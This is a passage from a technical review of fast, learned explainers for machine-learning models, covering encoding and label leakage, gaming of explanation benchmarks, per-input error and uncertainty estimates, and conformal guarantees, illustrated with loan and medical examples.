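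REAL-X builds this idea into the explainer. It trains its predictor on random selections of features, and trains the selector to choose a few features that let this predictor get the right answer. The selector no longer gains anything by showing a postcode to signal approval, because the predictor has never learned that signal.

The table gives results for MNIST and rankings from a separate test on chest X-rays. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains the selector and predictor together.

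| Method | MNIST accuracy, own predictor | MNIST accuracy, EVAL-X | Radiologists' average rank, X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |

L2X's 11.4% is about what a classifier would score by answering "1" for every image. The gap between REAL-X and BASE-X suggests that the improvement comes from separate training, not a better optimiser. REAL-X also selected the eleventh feature for every input in the synthetic data, but 3% to 11% of its selections were irrelevant features, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

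For the X-rays, the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, which about half of the patients had. The three jointly trained methods were at least 73% accurate with their own predictors but 52% to 54% accurate under EVAL-X, little better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections for 50 X-rays, shown in random order, by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. The radiologists nearly always put REAL-X first. Its selections tended to follow the edges of the heart, where a doctor would look. That makes them plausible, but a radiologist can't tell from a selection whether a classifier relies on the same regions.

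### Raising the score without the model's reasoning

A high EVAL-X score doesn't show this either. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) explained film-review classifications using nothing from the model except its predicted label. They counted how often each word occurred in positive and negative training reviews, then showed the words in each new review that were most typical of the predicted class. The evaluator was 83.7% accurate with ten of these words and 92.4% accurate with 100, compared with 92.5% for the model. Hsia and colleagues also point out that anyone with access to the evaluator can search each review for a single word that makes the evaluator return the desired label.

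The evaluator correctly treats these words as evidence for the label, but its score can't show whether the model used them. When given only one word per review, chosen without access to the evaluator, the evaluator had an accuracy of 61.5%, so EVAL-X would still have flagged the shortest explanations.

ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models, was even easier to exploit. It measures how the model's confidence changes when it receives only the highlighted words, or everything except them. Hsia and colleagues added a detector that recognised these incomplete texts and set the confidence to the values that score best. Predictions and highlights for ordinary reviews stayed the same, but the combined score for randomly highlighted words rose from −0.05 to 0.77, out of a maximum of 1. The best method without the detector scored 0.37. This trick wouldn't work against EVAL-X, because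 its evaluator is separate from the model.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give encoding a precise meaning. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(label | values shown) ≠ P(label | values shown, and the explainer chose to show exactly these features)

Their main example has three yes-or-no features, which could describe the chest-pain patients. Scan A, scan B and a blood test are each positive or negative with equal probability, independently of one another. The blood test result determines which scan is relevant, and the outcome matches the relevant scan in 90% of cases. The explainer shows only the relevant scan.

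Someone who sees scan A by chance should expect the outcome to match it in 70% of cases, the average of 90% when A is relevant and 50% when it isn't. But when the explainer chooses scan A, the outcome matches it in 90% of cases. The extra 20 percentage points come from the blood test, which the explanation leaves out.

REAL-X can arrive at this explanation even though its predictor learns no code. The predictor gives a 70% probability to the outcome that matches the visible scan. If the selector can show only one feature, it does best by showing the scan that most often matches the outcome, which is the relevant one. Puli and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where REAL-X, limited to one feature, followed the pattern for at least 80% of inputs. They also built images in which a colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X showed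 the relevant animal and left out the colour in every image.

EVAL-X doesn't catch this. The table applies it to the two scans, with each score being the average log-probability of the true outcome, so values closer to zero are better:

| Features shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood test and relevant scan | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Relevant scan only | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
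| Always scan A | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |

Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X always gives the best score overall to an explanation that doesn't encode. But when explanations may show only one feature, the encoding explanation scores highest. The retraining test ROAR does worse, since it can give an encoding explanation the best possible score.

STRIPE-X, their proposed test, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

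STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (information that the choice of features adds about the label, given their values)

For the relevant scan, the added information is about 0.10, and the table uses α = 20, as in their experiments. A score below −0.69, the score here for guessing from label frequencies alone, indicates encoding. For any pair of encoding and non-encoding explanations, some α ranks the two correctly, but the theorem doesn't provide one α that works for all pairs. Estimating the penalty also requires training another network, and a large α magnifies that network's errors.

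Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to explanations written by the language model Llama 3. Each short review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The prompt asked for the sentiment about the film and all the words that determined the answer. In more than 70% of cases, Llama gave the correct adjective but left out the final sentence, which was needed to know which adjective applied to the film. The explanations received a STRIPE-X score of −2.78.

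### Choosing features without using hidden ones

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives the condition a selector must meet to avoid giving anything away. The probability of each selection may depend only on the values of the selected features. A selector that shows scan A alone for one patient must therefore be equally likely to do so for every patient with the same scan A result, regardless of their blood test results.

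They used this condition to test existing methods on a problem with ten yes-or-no features. With so few features, they could compute the best accuracy possible without leakage for each number of features shown. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another selector, TabNet, all exceeded that limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, which is impossible under the label's formula unless the choice of features encodes information about the label.

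SUWR, their alternative, selects features in steps. It makes its first choice without any information about the input, bases each later choice only on the values already shown, and never removes a feature. For the chest-pain patients, it could always show the blood test first and then the relevant scan. On the synthetic datasets with eleven features, SUWR selected the eleventh for every input and found at least 97% of the relevant features. On small pictures of clothing, it was more accurate with six patches than a method that showed the same ten patches of every picture.

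But SUWR needs more than a single forward pass, because it runs the selector again at each step. If it adds one feature at a time, selecting many features takes many runs. SUWR also makes its own predictions from the features it shows, so using it to explain an existing model would mean training it on that model's outputs.

Hide&Seek, by Ellinson and colleagues, keeps joint training and the single pass. It fills hidden features with random values drawn from the data instead of zeros, so the predictor can't easily tell which features are hidden. To make training easier, it replaces a proportion of each feature instead of hiding some features completely. In the median run, it found the eleventh feature for every input. Training and explaining took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

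The proof that Hide&Seek can't leak covers a version that hides features completely and draws realistic replacements based on the visible ones, but the tested version does neither. Ellinson and colleagues also count REAL-X as free of leakage because it trains its predictor separately from its selector, but tests by Oosterhuis, Puli and their colleagues show that separate training isn't enough to prevent leakage. Hide&Seek's selector processes the complete input before choosing features, so nothing in its design ensures that its choice is independent of the features it hides.

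### Making one class look too likely

Explainers that score every feature can give away the answer in another way. Most of them, including FastSHAP and ordinary SHAP, explain one class at a time, and the user has to pick the class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that this choice can leak into the explanation.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts whether patients will be readmitted, and half of them are. One phrase in a patient's notes, taken alone, raises the probability to 80%, and another lowers it to 20%. Together they leave it at 50%. If someone explains the true outcome, the first phrase gets the top score when the patient was readmitted, and the second does when the patient wasn't. An evaluator that receives only the top phrase then gives the true outcome a probability of 80% in both cases, although the complete notes justify only 50%, a problem called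 label leakage.

One remedy is to explain the predicted class, which depends only on the input. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove that the true label then can't leak on average. But the explanation can still make the predicted class look too likely. In one of their examples, a model predicts a 52% risk of death for a patient, and a clinician with little time reads only the highlighted passages. If the highlights support only the predicted class, the clinician misses the evidence against it.

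They therefore propose a value function that doesn't favour any class:

v(S) = −KL( prediction from all features ‖ prediction from S )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A coalition has a high value if it reproduces the model's full prediction, including its uncertainty. SHAP-KL estimates the Shapley values of this function separately for each input, and FastSHAP-KL trains an explainer to output them.

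On electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes, the evaluator predicted the true label better from the top features chosen by several class-specific methods than from all the features. Part of this gain could come from the evaluator handling small selections better than complete inputs. The KL versions can't leak the label on average, yet they also showed a slight gain on two datasets, which gives an idea of the evaluator's error. The gain was larger for the class-specific methods.

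When the class-specific methods explained the predicted class instead, the advantage of the KL versions was less consistent. The table shows the average log-probability of the true label as features are added in ranked order, so values closer to zero are better:

| Method | Electrocardiograms | Retina | Discharge notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
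| SHAP with a surrogate | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |

The KL versions also discard information that some users need. In the hospital example, the ordinary Shapley values for "readmitted" are +0.3 for the first phrase and −0.3 for the second. Under the KL value function, both phrases get 0 because together they leave the prediction unchanged. A doctor would learn more from the signed scores, if the display includes the negative ones. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath accept that class-specific scores remain useful when the class is the same for every input, as when chemists look for the parts of molecules that stop bacteria from growing.

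### Is amortisation to blame?

The one-pixel code works only if the predictor adapts to the selector's choices. FastSHAP has no such predictor, because its targets v(S) come from a model or surrogate that stays fixed while the explainer trains. Its coalitions are also random, so the explainer can't use them to send a signal. Moving all 10 of the loan applicant's points to the postcode would raise the loss. ViaSHAP trains prediction and explanation together, but its predictions use the complete input, and it also draws its coalitions at random.

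FastSHAP's label leakage comes from the class-specific Shapley values it estimates, not from its speed, so running KernelSHAP to convergence instead wouldn't remove it.

Even encoding in Puli and colleagues' sense can occur without any learned explainer. For the patients with two scans, the exact Shapley values for the more likely outcome are:

| Feature | Scans agree | Scans disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
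| Relevant scan | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Other scan | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Blood test | 0 | 0.20 |

The relevant scan always ranks first, so an interface that displays only the top feature would show that scan and hide the blood test, just as the encoding explanation above does. Displaying all three features with their scores avoids the problem, because the selection is then the same for every patient. A lender that lists only its main reasons should test both the shortened list and the scores behind it, whether a network or a sampler produced those scores.

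## How wrong can a fast explanation be for one input, and can this be detected?

A rejected loan applicant receives one explanation, but most accuracy figures for learned explainers are averages over many inputs. Suppose a lender's explainer has a squared error of 1 for 9,990 applicants. For ten others, it assigns all 10 points to the postcode, giving (0, 0, 10) instead of (6, 4, 0), a squared error of 152. The average error is about 1.15. An explainer with an error of 1.15 for every applicant would have the same average but be much safer to use.

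Those ten applicants are the best argument for computing each explanation separately. The training data probably contains few applicants like them, so correcting their explanations would lower the training loss only slightly. Using more computing time to explain each prediction doesn't help either, because the explainer returns the same scores every time.

### Errors that shrink and errors that repeat

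A sampler's error shrinks as it draws more samples, and users can estimate the error from the spread between runs. *GRAIL*, the method for explaining time series, has a slow version that samples random orders, and its standard error fell almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of orders. With 128 orders, the noise was about 14% of the average attribution, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from the longest run.

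There is also a formal bound. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which uses Shapley values to score training examples and reasoning steps, derives it from Hoeffding's inequality. For outputs between 0 and 1, d features and M random orders, every true value is at least the estimate minus

b = 2 · √( log(2d/δ) / (2M) )

with probability 1 − δ. For 196 patches, 1,000 orders and 95% confidence, b is 0.13. An attribution that spreads a probability of 1 evenly over the patches gives each one 0.005, so the bound is far too loose to be useful here. The spread between runs is more informative.

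Two runs of a sampler can give very different explanations for the same input. In an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), a model confidently rejected a credit applicant, and one run highlighted the loan's duration, among other features. A second run on the same model and applicant highlighted savings, checking account status and credit history. A lender can discover this by running the sampler twice, but a learned explainer gives the same explanation every time, so rerunning it can't reveal an error.

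A sampler's runs can agree with each other and still be wrong. Condensing the background data into a few typical rows made the runs agree better, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full data. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates of this kind also don't account for the choice of value function.

### Correct totals with wrong scores

GRAIL's learned explainer, GRAIL-FAST, shows how much accuracy can be lost in exchange for speed. GRAIL divides a signal into regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and hides a region by generating a plausible replacement. It measures faithfulness as the correlation between the regions' ranks and the model's response when each region is replaced.

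The first of GRAIL-FAST's two versions uses FastSHAP's loss and is roughly 700 to 3,200 times faster than the slow method. On one set of synthetic signals it scored −0.18, compared with 0.62 for the slow method. On a second synthetic dataset it scored 0.00 and the slow method scored 0.78. It did better on two sets of real electrocardiograms, scoring 0.56 on one and 0.38 on the other.

The attributions had the correct sum on every dataset, to within 10⁻¹⁴, because normalisation guarantees it. This does not show that the individual attributions are correct, since the explanation (0, 0, 10) also has the correct sum.

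One possible cause was that training hid regions with pieces of other signals, while the test used generated replacements. Retraining with generated replacements barely changed the scores (−0.20 and 0.01). *GRAIL* concludes that the classifier's response to a replaced region is close to noise in this synthetic data, so an explainer that uses a single forward pass has little to learn from.

The second version of GRAIL-FAST casts some doubt on that. It learns from attributions that the slow method has already computed, and its network also receives a rough measure of how the classifier responds when parts of the signal are hidden. It is about 300 times faster than the slow method. The slow method's scores differ from those above because this test used different signals.

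| Data | Slow method | GRAIL-FAST, second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | 0.556 |
| Synthetic signals with extra variables | 0.921 | 0.694 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| Electrocardiograms with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.533 |

A fast explainer can therefore learn a lot even from the synthetic signals. The second version changed both the training target and the network, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. These results are also averages, and the worst explanation of a single heartbeat could be much less faithful.

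### When the model or the data changes

An explainer can also become inaccurate after training, when the model it explains changes. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* tested this on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind small enough to compute exact Shapley values. An agent learned to play while an explainer learned to explain its predictions. With one or two explainer updates per agent update, the explainer's error spiked when the agent's play improved sharply, but with ten or fifty, the error stayed fairly low.

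The same study trained a surrogate on situations earlier versions of the agent had encountered. Giving more weight to actions the final agent would choose reduced the error, but data collected by the final agent still worked better.

*TVE* (2023) pre-trains an explainer for vision transformers on a large image collection. The explainer still worked well, without further training, after fine-tuning had changed the whole classifier. Fine-tuning probably changes a model less than training a new one from scratch, so a lender that replaces its model shouldn't rely on this result.

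### Warnings from the explained model

Uncertainty in the explained model's prediction is a warning sign that the explanation may be unreliable, and it takes little computation to measure. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measure how much a prediction varies between the trees of a random forest, or between runs of a neural network with random units switched off. Fifty such runs add only 1% to the computation of an explanation that takes 5,000 runs.

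An explanation counted as stable if its feature ranking stayed similar when noise was added to the input. Keeping only the half of the inputs with the lowest model uncertainty raised the share of stable explanations from about 81% to 99.6% on a dataset of dried beans. On a wine dataset, the share rose only from about 64% to 73.5%, because the model's uncertainty varied much less between wines.

An unstable explanation isn't necessarily wrong. These tests used TreeSHAP, which has no sampling noise, so the instability came from the model, and a slower explanation method would not have removed it. The results therefore support withholding explanations for uncertain predictions more strongly than they support sending those inputs to a slower method, which Mikriukov and colleagues also propose. The tests didn't cover learned explainers, which can fail on an input even when the model is confident.

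### Sending doubtful inputs to a sampler

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, estimate the uncertainty of the explainer itself. Inputs with low uncertainty keep the fast explanation. For the rest, the method also runs a sampler and mixes the two results. It measures uncertainty in one of two ways:

- Deep uncertainty is the disagreement among several explainers trained with different random seeds, 20 in the experiments. It averages the variance of the scores over all features. If three explainers give the loan applicant (5, 5, 0), (6, 4, 0) and (7, 3, 0), the variances are 2/3, 2/3 and 0, and their average is 0.44.
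- Learned uncertainty comes from a second small network, which predicts the squared distance between the fast explanation and a sampled one.

Disagreement between explainers reveals only errors that vary with the random seed. Twenty explainers trained on the same data could all wrongly give the postcode 10 points, and their deep uncertainty would be zero.

The user chooses the share of inputs, α, that should keep the fast explanation. The threshold is the uncertainty below which that share of a separate calibration set falls. Above it, the explanation becomes

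λ · fast + (1 − λ) · sampled

Suppose the fast explanation for the loan applicant is (8, 6, −4) and the sampler draws one random order with income first, giving (4, 6, 0). Their squared errors are 24 and 8. We can mix the two explanations, giving weight λ to the fast one and 1 − λ to the sampled one. If their average squared errors are A and M, and the two errors are unrelated, the mix has an average squared error of λ²A + (1 − λ)²M. This is smallest when λ = M/(A + M). Using 24 for A and 8 for M gives λ = 8/32 = 1/4. The mix is then (5, 6, −1), and its squared error is 6, lower than that of either explanation alone.

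If repayment history comes first, the sampled explanation is (8, 2, 0) and the mix is (8, 3, −1), again with an error of 6. But the first mix ranks repayment history above income, which the fast explanation did not do. The weight minimises squared error, but it can still make the ranking worse.

The exact values are unknown in practice, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a second sampled explanation in their place. They group calibration inputs by uncertainty and, for each group, choose the weight λ that brings the mix closest to this second explanation. Noise in the second explanation should matter little in a large group, because it averages out if it is independent of the first explanation.

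If the sampler uses n model evaluations, the average number per explanation is

1 + (1 − α) · n

where the 1 stands for the explainer's own forward pass. For a text of 100 tokens, 12 random orders take 1,201 evaluations. Keeping 80% of texts on the fast path gives an average of 1 + 0.2 × 1,201 ≈ 241. To bring the average down to 100, α must rise to about 92%. Deep uncertainty adds another 19 forward passes for every text. One text in five still has to wait for the full sampling run, so the method doesn't suit a monitor that must explain every heartbeat immediately.

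### Results for the worst-explained inputs

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the method on census records, online news articles, Yelp reviews and Toxigen, a set of texts for detecting toxic language. The table shows the fast explainer's mean squared error before any mixing. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Dataset | All inputs | Half with the lowest uncertainty | Other half |
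| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census | 0.014 | under 0.003 | over 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | under 0.025 | over 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | under 0.07 | over 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | under 0.007 | over 0.057 |

The uncertainty measures separated good explanations from bad ones very well on the census and Toxigen data, and less well on news. For the two language models, sorting the texts by learned uncertainty worked almost as well as sorting them by the true errors of their explanations.

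Mixing in samples for 20% of inputs consistently improved the worst explanations. On Yelp, the worst 4% then had a higher rank correlation with the reference values than the worst 10% had before. In one review the model classified as negative, the fast explainer wrongly highlighted "Better than" and missed "not amazing". The mixed explanation highlighted "not amazing" and reduced the squared error from 0.31 to 0.07.

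Mixing also did better than replacing the doubtful explanations with sampled ones. On news and Toxigen, the sampled explanations had larger errors than the fast ones, so replacement increased the average error, while mixing reduced it.

The Yelp explanations remained poor overall, although their average rank correlation rose from 0.2 to just over 0.3. The fast explainer was only a linear layer on top of the language model's representations, trained on 2,000 reviews. The reference values were also noisy because they came from KernelSHAP with about 8,000 coalitions. Yang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP at this setting still ranks the words of a Yelp review quite differently from run to run.

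### The error predictor learns from noisy estimates

Noise in the reference explanations can inflate learned uncertainty estimates. Ideally, the second network would learn from the explainer's true errors, but measuring those requires accurate reference values. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead used explanations sampled with 12 random orders. As with noisy training labels, the sampling noise adds its variance to the measured squared error, so the network learns to predict the explainer's squared error plus that variance.

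For example, one applicant has strongly interacting features, a fast explanation with a true squared error of 1, and sampling noise of 8. A second applicant's features don't interact, so sampling adds no noise, but the fast explanation has a squared error of 5. The network learns to predict the sum of error and noise, which is 9 for the first applicant and 5 for the second. A threshold between 5 and 9 therefore sends the first applicant to the sampler, which replaces a good explanation with a noisy one. The second applicant keeps a poor explanation that sampling a single random order would have corrected.

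One remedy is to label each training input twice, estimate the noise from the difference between the two labels, and subtract that estimate from the target. This doubles the computation needed for the labels.

The error predictor was also trained on the same inputs as the explainer. If the explainer has partly memorised its training labels, its errors on those inputs will look smaller than its errors on new ones.

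The predictor ranked the language-model explanations well despite both problems. But the test inputs came from the same datasets as the training inputs, so the results don't show whether it would detect an applicant unlike any in the training data. The predictor is also a learned network, so it may fail on the same unusual applicants as the explainer.

### What conformal methods guarantee

An uncertainty score ranks explanations but doesn't limit their errors. Conformal prediction, a general technique for attaching error margins to predictions, does so with a stated probability. Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, apply it to each feature's score separately:

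1. Set aside calibration inputs and compute reference explanations for them.
2. Record the explainer's absolute error for the feature on each of these inputs.
3. With 99 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, take the 90th smallest error.
4. Add and subtract this error from the score of each new input.

If the 90th smallest error for income is 1.5 points and the explainer gives income 5.5 points for a new applicant, the interval runs from 4 to 7. The guarantee requires the new applicant to come from the same distribution as the calibration applicants. The new applicant's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds for any explainer, but less accurate ones produce wider intervals.

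The 90% is an average over applicants. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, the intervals could miss for every one of them, be right for everyone else, and still meet the guarantee. So conformal intervals only partly address the objection about unusual inputs. Each interval also covers only one feature. For the intervals for 13 features to all be right together with 90% confidence, a simple correction raises the confidence required for each to about 99.2%, which requires at least 129 calibration inputs.

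Making intervals wider for difficult inputs can help. This method divides each calibration error by an estimate of that input's difficulty, such as its distance from the training data, then scales the new input's interval by its own estimated difficulty. It is useful only if the estimate is good and quick to compute. On 30 tabular datasets, computing intervals based on nearest neighbours took longer than running TreeSHAP.

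Computing the reference explanations takes longer for images. KernelSHAP would need 50 to 200 hours to explain a vision transformer's predictions for 99 images. If the lender retrains its model, it needs new reference explanations even if it keeps the same explainer, because the old calibration errors no longer apply.

Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024), in *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*, give a guarantee for the explanation as a whole. They predict how similar it is to the true Shapley values and put a conformal interval around that prediction. A user can then reject an explanation whose similarity might be too low. In tests on 20 tabular datasets, the intervals were narrow enough to be informative. However, this method also needs true Shapley values for calibration, and its guarantee again holds on average over inputs.

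*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) avoids the need for reference explanations by checking whether the highest-scoring pixels are enough to preserve the predicted class. For each calibration image, the method finds the highest score threshold at which the pixels above it are enough. It then chooses a common threshold low enough for, say, 95% of the images. For a new image from the same distribution, the pixels above this threshold should be enough to preserve the predicted class with 95% probability.

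This guarantee doesn't limit the error of the scores. Even random scores could satisfy it if the selected region covered almost the whole image. Region size is therefore the useful way to compare explainers, and FastSHAP's regions were generally the smallest of five explainers on six image datasets. The selected region can also fail to preserve the class, because lowering the threshold adds pixels that may favour another class. In the experiments, the share of preserved predictions was closer to the chosen confidence level when the method selected larger segments instead of single pixels.

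### Checking a disputed explanation

None of these methods guarantees a correct explanation for a particular unusual input. If the lender can still run the model, it can check a disputed explanation by sampling random orders with the same value function. For the loan applicant, one random order and its reverse give (6, 4, 0), which is enough to show that an explanation of (0, 0, 10) is wrong. For an image with 196 patches, 20 random orders take about 3,900 evaluations, or 23 seconds at 0.006 seconds each. That is enough to find large errors, and more orders will reveal smaller ones.
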